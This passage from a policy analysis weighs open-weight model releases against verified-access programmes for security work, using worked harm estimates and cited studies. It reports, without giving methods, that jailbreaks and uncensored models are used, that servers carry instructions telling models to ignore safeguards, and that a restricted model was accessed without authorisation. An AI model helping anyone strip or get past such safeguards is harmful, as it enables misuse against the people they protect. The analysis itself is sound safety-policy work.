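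Other things changed in the same weeks. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists fifteen notable open releases between 16 June and 14 July. GLM-5.2 would have attracted users whatever happened to Fable, because it was the best open model when it came out. Customers who lost Fable could still use Opus or one of OpenAI's models, so they didn't need open weights to keep working.

Even with clean data, the episode would show how customers respond when a product disappears for everyone, not how one person responds to a refusal. A refused user can still use the closed service for everything else and may need another model for only a few minutes. OpenRouter is best placed to study this because it handles requests to both closed and open models from the same accounts. It could count how often users send a request to an open model soon after a closed one refuses, and record which open model they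 choose. If a provider reports when a filter has stopped an answer, OpenRouter might be able to do this without reading the conversations.

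## Could verified access serve refused users better than an open release?

Verified access is usually the better option for a security professional at an established organisation who applies before an emergency. It offers stronger models than American developers have been willing to publish, and the provider can still watch for misuse and cut people off. It works much less well for people who can't or won't prove who they are, or whose data must stay in-house. It does nothing to divert casual misusers, who have little chance of approval.

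The best-documented programmes, OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, are both for cybersecurity. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards on at every level of its programme, so a virologist whom Claude refuses would need some other arrangement.

### From application to withdrawal

The two companies follow similar steps:

1. The applicant describes their organisation and the security work they want to do.
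2. The company checks who is applying. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), individuals need a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI verifies organisations through an outside firm, Persona, and then makes its own checks, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.
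3. If the company approves the application, it relaxes refusals for certain kinds of work. By default both companies allow only internal security work, and OpenAI requires explicit permission to test any system the user doesn't own. Anthropic bans denial-of-service attacks, extortion and any request with a stated malicious purpose, whatever the user's level of access.
4. The company monitors use. Anthropic retains participants' data to help it detect misuse, though it exempts some organisations.
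5. The company can withdraw access. Anthropic may do so at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### Who can get in

OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers, Blue and Red, in August 2026. Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three tiers in October.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | None given |
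| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced vulnerability research and authorised attack testing | None given |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attack testing and exploit development | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Attack testing of critical infrastructure | None |

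OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak by 3 September. How many people Anthropic has admitted to its verification programme is unclear. Anthropic also runs Project Glasswing, a more selective scheme that gives organisations access to its Mythos models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that Glasswing began with about 50 participants and added 150 in June. Neither company seems to have published how many applicants it turns down, which would be a better measure of how well these programmes serve refused users.

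Small firms and freelancers face the most obstacles. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access only if it has been in business for at least a year and employs at least two testers with offensive security certificates. Freelancers can't apply for that tier. To use OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, an individual must have a paid plan and a physical security key, and live in a region where the programme is available.

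Applicants also have little recourse if verification goes wrong. In August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification. By November it let some people try again, but its support staff still couldn't overrule a decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some individuals from Blue because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access.

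### What approval unlocks

Approval for Blue, the lower tier, may not be enough for users with advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of such requests for ordinary users and 2.0 per cent for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through the higher tier, Red, completed 95.0 per cent.

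Blue made so little difference because it removed the separate filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's own refusal training in place. The comparison is a poor test of Blue as a service for ordinary defenders, because OpenAI chose requests that belong in the Red tier. Blue may help far more with analysing an attack log, but OpenAI gave no figure for that kind of work.

Approved users don't always get the newest models on relaxed terms either. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for hacking, the level above High. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, limited advanced security work on Astra to a small group of testers at first, with Blue users to follow. At the end of November, most Blue users still had standard safeguards on Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They had reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, so an individual who can't apply for Red gets reduced refusals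 on a strong model but not on OpenAI's best.

Anthropic is more generous to independent researchers. Since October, those with Defense Access have been able to use Mythos models with relaxed safeguards. No American developer has released a comparable open-weight model.

### Emergencies and confidential data

Rob Lee, a former chief of research at SANS, argues in a post-mortem he co-wrote of the Hugging Face intrusion that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He is right about anyone who applies during an attack. That intrusion lasted about four days, so even a two-day wait would have used up half of it. A team that had enrolled a month earlier would be much better placed, but Anthropic warns approved users that they may still meet refusals on work their tier allows. At most organisations, an administrator also has to switch the access on after approval.

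The changes since July haven't solved this problem. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme, but the Blue and Red tiers closely resemble access levels it already offered in June. The August expansion added a more capable specialist model and tighter security, including the physical keys for individuals. Anthropic's October tiers explicitly permit incident response and set the two-day target, though Anthropic hasn't linked them to the Hugging Face case. Neither company describes an emergency route for defenders who are under attack and haven't enrolled.

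Verified access also requires users to send their data to the provider, which Hugging Face avoided by running GLM-5.2 in-house. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store retained data in cloud systems they control. That would ease the worry about storage, but the model would still run on somebody else's computers.

### Foreign and unverified users

Foreign users have a further reason to be wary. The export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June targeted only foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. Now that Anthropic collects passports from some users, it might be able to obey a similar order by cutting off only the foreigners among them. That would be better for Americans, but a security team in Brazil or India would have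 good reason to keep an open model ready.

The government's role is also hard to predict. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted Dean Ball complaining that the United States had run an "informal" licensing regime for AI since Mythos, "with no consistent rules". Ball was talking about state power over AI in general, but a foreign company deciding whether to depend on Claude faces the same lack of consistent rules.

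Cost is an easier barrier to remove. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidise Daybreak for water utilities, local governments, community banks, open-source maintainers and similar groups, and it wants defenders to use the money within six months. It is starting with the United States and intends to include partner countries. The subsidy won't help users who want to stay anonymous.

Verified access may make things worse for professionals who remain outside it, because a separate route for approved users makes it easier for a provider to refuse more requests from everyone else. Anthropic was deliberately conservative when it launched Fable 5 and expected to divert some legitimate security work to the older Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). OpenAI likewise expected Astra to obstruct legitimate work more than the company ultimately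 intended, and it applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk. Some of the people these safeguards stop will presumably turn to open models, so a programme meant to help refused professionals could increase that shift among those it leaves out.

### What each option means for misusers

A casual misuser is unlikely to submit a passport and buy a security key to get one harmful answer. Verified access keeps such people out, but they can still download another model. An open release might stop a few of them by refusing their requests, though probably not many now that some Chinese models also refuse plainly worded harmful requests.

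Determined misusers have more to gain from verified access than from an open release, since an approved account gives them a stronger model with fewer refusals. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber provided a tool that gets past a Mac's password protection and decrypts the browser's cookies, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused the request even with Blue access. An authorised tester may need such a tool, but a thief using a tester's stolen account could also obtain it.

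Controlled access has already failed at least once. In April, an unauthorised group got into Claude Mythos Preview, reportedly through one of Anthropic's outside vendors. Fortune (2026) relayed reports that the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access.

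That is a real weakness, but the provider can close a stolen account, and the thief doesn't keep the model. With an open release, a determined misuser keeps a weaker model permanently, and nobody can see how they use it. Verified access therefore seems safer as long as the provider notices intruders reasonably quickly. The Mythos case gives some reason to doubt that it would.

### Giving people the results without the model

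Both companies are also trying to let customers benefit from a restricted model without giving it instructions. Since 21 August, businesses on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that misuse is most likely when someone can steer the model directly, and much less likely when they receive only a patch or an alert. Security companies are also building Mythos into their own products, and OpenAI's partners had announced more than 35 products and services using Daybreak models by early September.

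A small hospital could use one of these products without going through the AI company's verification itself. But someone decoding an intruder's disguised traffic will need answers to questions that the product's designers didn't foresee. That person could hire a specialist firm instead, since Anthropic lets approved firms use Claude on a customer's behalf if their staff review the work before handing it over.

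### Sharing weights with approved organisations

*Beyond the Binary*, by researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a compromise between a hosted service and an open release. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a frontier model passed a defined danger threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer would let only credentialed researchers download it. The proposal is modeled on medical databases such as the UK Biobank, whose operators vet researchers and require them to keep the data secure. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can work with the model but can't copy its weights.

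This could be the best arrangement for the professionals it admits, because they could run a strong model on their own machines and keep their data private. A virology laboratory might receive a version that retains the knowledge its developer removed from the public one. But each recipient would need powerful hardware and good enough security to protect the model files, so the scheme would probably admit fewer people than Daybreak does. Casual misusers would gain nothing from it and would keep using the open pool.

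The main danger is a leak. If each of n recipients has the same independent chance p of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the chance that the weights leak from any one recipient within a year is 1 per cent, an invented figure. With 50 recipients, about as many as Glasswing had at first, the chance of at least one leak is about 40 per cent. With 200, it is about 87 per cent. Real organisations differ in how careful they are, and an attacker would target the least careful. So the more refused professionals a developer tries to serve this way, the less likely it is to keep the weights private.

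Meta's first Llama model is a precedent for verified access. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights only to researchers it had approved, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them online for anyone to download.

A leak of this kind could be worse than a deliberate open release. The developer would have chosen restricted sharing because the model was too dangerous to publish, and it might have trained the researchers' copy to refuse less. Anthropic could shut out the group that gained access to Mythos Preview, but it could not have done so if the group had copied the weights. A hidden mark in each recipient's copy might show who had leaked it, but that would only help the developer decide whom to trust next time.

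Restricted sharing therefore makes the most sense for a few well-protected laboratories that need a model in-house. For the thousands of security professionals whom closed services might refuse, a hosted programme is safer, and its operators could do more to make it quick and open to foreigners.

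## How can the diverted use and the added capability be weighed against each other?

A safety-tuned release reduces harm overall if its safeguards prevent more casual misuse than the model enables elsewhere. Nobody has measured enough to tell whether this is true of gpt-oss or any other release. Even so, a simple calculation with invented numbers shows that the answer depends mainly on how many casual misusers switch to the model, and on whether it gives determined misusers anything they couldn't already get.

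### A worked example

Two formulas cover the basic trade-off:

Harm averted = users already on unsafeguarded models × share who switch × share who keep the safeguards on × share of harm those safeguards prevent × harm per user

Harm added = determined misusers × extra harm each can do beyond the best model they already had

An open release always brings both diverted use and added capability, because the developer can't choose who uses the model, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out.

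Suppose 100,000 people use open models with few or no safeguards. Let one unit be the harm a typical casual misuser does in a year. Suppose also that 30 per cent of the casual misusers switch to the new model, 80 per cent of those who switch leave its safeguards on, and the safeguards prevent half of the harm that group would otherwise do. These numbers are all illustrative.

| Group | People | Calculation | Result |
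|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate users | 90,000 | No harm on either model | No harm averted, but useful service |
| Casual misusers | 9,900 | 9,900 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 | 1,188 units averted |
| Determined misusers, who strip the safeguards | 100 | 100 × extra harm each | Break-even at 11.88 extra units each |

The release may also draw people away from closed services. Suppose 1,000 casual misusers had been using a monitored service that limited them to 0.2 units of harm each. On the open model they would do 0.6 units each, since 80 per cent of them keep safeguards that prevent half the harm (1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6). That adds 400 units of harm, which cuts the net benefit to 788 and the break-even point to 7.88 units per determined misuser. People who would have given up after a refusal should be counted the same way, with a starting harm of zero.

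The result depends heavily on the share of users who switch. If that share were 10 per cent instead of 30, the safeguards would avert 396 units, and the release would do slightly more harm than good even if determined misusers gained nothing from it. Existing usage figures don't identify refused users, so we can't use them to estimate which share is closer to the truth.

### Who keeps the safeguards on

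The people most likely to leave safeguards on are usually those who would do the least harm. Someone with an ordinary task rarely runs into a refusal, and so has much less reason to remove them than someone planning a serious attack.

Ignoring this link can greatly overstate the benefit. Suppose the 100 determined misusers each do 100 units of harm with the models they have now. The whole population then does 19,900 units, an average of 0.199 per person. Using that average in the first formula for all 100,000 people gives 2,388 units averted, twice the correct figure. The error comes from assuming that determined misusers would keep the safeguards on as often as everyone else.

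Some evidence for the link comes from cybercrime. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of criminal forums, found that discussion had moved from custom-made criminal chatbots to jailbreaks for offline open models. These models were generally slower and far less useful than hosted ones, and needed significant computing resources. The study concluded that safeguards were making it harder for newcomers to use AI for crime at scale. But this depended partly on the open alternatives being poor. A much better open model would weaken that barrier once somebody removed its safeguards, even if its developer had trained it carefully.

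The security company ThreatDown reports that criminals increasingly rent access to legitimate frontier models instead of building their own. If so, an open model that is less capable than frontier models may add little to what many of them can already do.

Many people, however, remove safeguards for reasons unrelated to crime. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* identified applications built on models with their safeguards removed, of which 37 per cent were general-purpose chatbots and 16 per cent were document-processing tools. Police may use such models to simulate terrorist attacks, according to a researcher quoted in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

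Casual misuse is not always minor, either. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes the psychological, financial and reputational damage that non-consensual AI-generated sexual images do to their victims, most of whom are women and girls. It identifies open models as a key driver of the abuse but argues that developers could reduce it substantially without a ban on powerful models. A language model's refusals wouldn't stop a video generator from producing such images. Still, where unskilled people do much of the damage, safe defaults could be worth far more than in the worked example.

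Casual misusers also have convenient alternatives that don't require modifying a model. Venice.ai, a company that commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model, sells access to a model without the usual refusals for 20 cents per million input tokens. A safety-tuned download competes with services like this as well as with other downloads.

### One rare event can outweigh everything else

The break-even figure of 7.88 units is an average over 100 people, but the harm might come from only one of them. Suppose the release gives 99 of them no added ability to do harm and gives the other a small chance of causing a catastrophe that does 10 million units of harm. The release would then do net harm if it raised the yearly chance of that catastrophe by more than about 1 in 12,700 (788 ÷ 10,000,000). In almost every year, anyone checking the record would find only the 788 units of benefit.

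Experts have tried to estimate probabilities of this kind for biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 biologists and biosecurity specialists about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent, and at 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants didn't expect AI to match the team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

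An extra 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. If one open release were responsible for a hundredth of that increase, it would cause 12 expected deaths a year, and its safeguards would have to prevent as many elsewhere to offset them. Nobody knows whether a hundredth is too high or too low for any particular release, but the share should be close to zero for a model that adds no capability beyond what existing open models provide.

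The same experts put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4 per cent if governments and companies then took countermeasures. These measures included closed weights, protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders. Since the experts judged the measures together, the fall from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent can't be credited to closed weights alone.

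A laboratory trial gives some reason to think that the added danger was small in 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes the trial, in which the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models, a few of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. These percentages represent only about four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

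After seeing the result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said they would raise it to 0.7 per cent if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. In their view, even a large gain in laboratory skill would raise the risk much less than proportionally.

Novices do much better with AI when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models could bring people with limited biology training to expert level or beyond. The two results are compatible if practical laboratory skill is the main obstacle. Both are better evidence about novices than about the trained biologist who would be the most dangerous of the 100 determined misusers.

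### Which numbers are measurements and which are guesses

The share of harm that safeguards prevent has the best measured proxy. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) tested 20 modified open models and a handful of unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts. The modified models complied with 80.0 per cent and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent, so ordinary refusals blocked about 76 per cent of what a modified model would have answered. Using 0.76 instead of 0.5 in the worked example raises the harm averted to 1,806 units, lowers the harm from people who leave monitored services, and raises the break-even point to about 16. But nearly all the prompts were plain requests, and a real person who is refused can rephrase. An answer to an unsafe question also often leads to no harm.

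The share who keep safeguards on is much harder to estimate. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a scan of 175,108 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for installing open models. At least 201 of them, about 0.1 per cent, used standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number may be higher, because the scan could read only some servers' instructions. The figure also covers servers in general, most of which presumably belong to people with no harmful purpose, whereas the 80 per cent in the example applies to casual misusers.

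Download counts are a poor guide to the number of people in each group because they include repeat and automated downloads. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* recorded 43.1 million downloads of 8,608 uncensored models by September 2025, compared with 38.4 million for a single ordinary Qwen model. ThreatDown later counted more than 22 million downloads in 30 days.

The remaining quantities are guesses, because no one has published reliable figures for how many casual or determined misusers there are, what share would switch to a safety-tuned model, or how much harm each person does. On private use, NPR had to rely on anecdotes, such as one about a forum user who wanted help with scam calls and got a recommendation for a tool that removes refusals.

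Capability tests such as those by Wallace and colleagues measure only part of the extra harm a determined misuser could do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks cyber risk into the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack. In seven of its nine tentative scenarios, AI raised the total risk, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase.

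Small increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in harm. If a release raised a determined misuser's attempts, success rate and damage per success by 25 per cent each, the harm would almost double (1.25³ ≈ 1.95), but a developer who looked only at the success rate would see a rise of 25 per cent. Someone who already did 10 units of harm would do about 9.5 more, which exceeds the break-even point of 7.88.

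### Published models of open release

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out a framework for assessing marginal risk and found that existing research was insufficient to estimate it for most kinds of misuse. Formal models of open release have appeared since, but none covers the whole trade-off.

Some economic models leave misuse out. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) defines social welfare as the sum of companies' profits and consumers' benefits, so it doesn't count harm from crimes that a release makes possible. Safety researchers have modelled misuse in more detail for closed services. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) converts the effort needed to get past a service's safeguards into a yearly risk estimate. That method would need changing for open weights, because people can download copies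 with the refusals already removed.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest over software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while the defender has to find it, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Giving both sides a better AI model at once doesn't help the defender and can make matters worse, because the attacker still has less to do. Giving it to defenders first does help. This is a reason not to count every download of an open model by a security professional as a gain in security. But the analysis assumes that the developer controls when attackers get the capability, which isn't true of a model no better than Kimi K3.

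Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops that assumption and comes closest to the question here. Sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders can each find a substitute for a withheld model, at different speeds. The capability that a release has added for a group after t years is:

q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to that group, and λ is the rate at which the group would have found a substitute anyway. At Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, 39 per cent of the initial advantage remains after one year and 6 per cent after three. The harm a release adds therefore fades as other models catch up, unless someone has used the early advantage to do lasting damage.

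Commey also finds that removable safeguards can be worthwhile even if every sophisticated attacker removes them. Leaving aside differences in other benefits and in lasting losses, a safeguarded release beats an unrestricted one when:

δ × m > β × f × d

The left side is the casual misuse that safeguards prevent, where m is the amount under an unrestricted release and δ is the share they deter. The right side is the cost of over-refusal, where d is the defensive capability the model provides, f is the share that refusals obstruct and β is the harm each unit of obstructed capability would have prevented. With Commey's illustrative values, the left side is 0.38 and the right side is 0.195 × β, so the safeguards are worthwhile unless β exceeds about 2. The worked example ignores the cost of over-refusal because it treats legitimate users as having no effect on harm, although a security team that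 a model refuses may fail to stop somebody else's attack.

Commey then compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by open release, a safeguarded open release, and an open release with minimal restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, the safeguarded release did best in 43.6 per cent, early access for defenders in 31.3 per cent and controlled access in 18.3 per cent. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and aren't probabilities. With wider ranges, safeguarded release and controlled access were almost level, at 33.4 and 32.3 per cent. Controlled access did best in 38.2 per cent of cases where casual misuse was in the top quarter of its range, and in 2.5 per cent where it was in the bottom quarter.

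That last result partly reflects how Commey treats casual misusers. In the baseline, controlled access allows 4 per cent of the casual misuse that an unrestricted release would, and a safeguarded release allows 38 per cent. Commey's calculation therefore always counts opening the model as adding casual misuse, and it omits people who already use a less safe open model and would switch to the safeguarded one. Including them would favour the safeguarded release, and the size of the effect would depend on how many switch. The share who would switch is not among the six quantities that Commey says researchers still need to measure.
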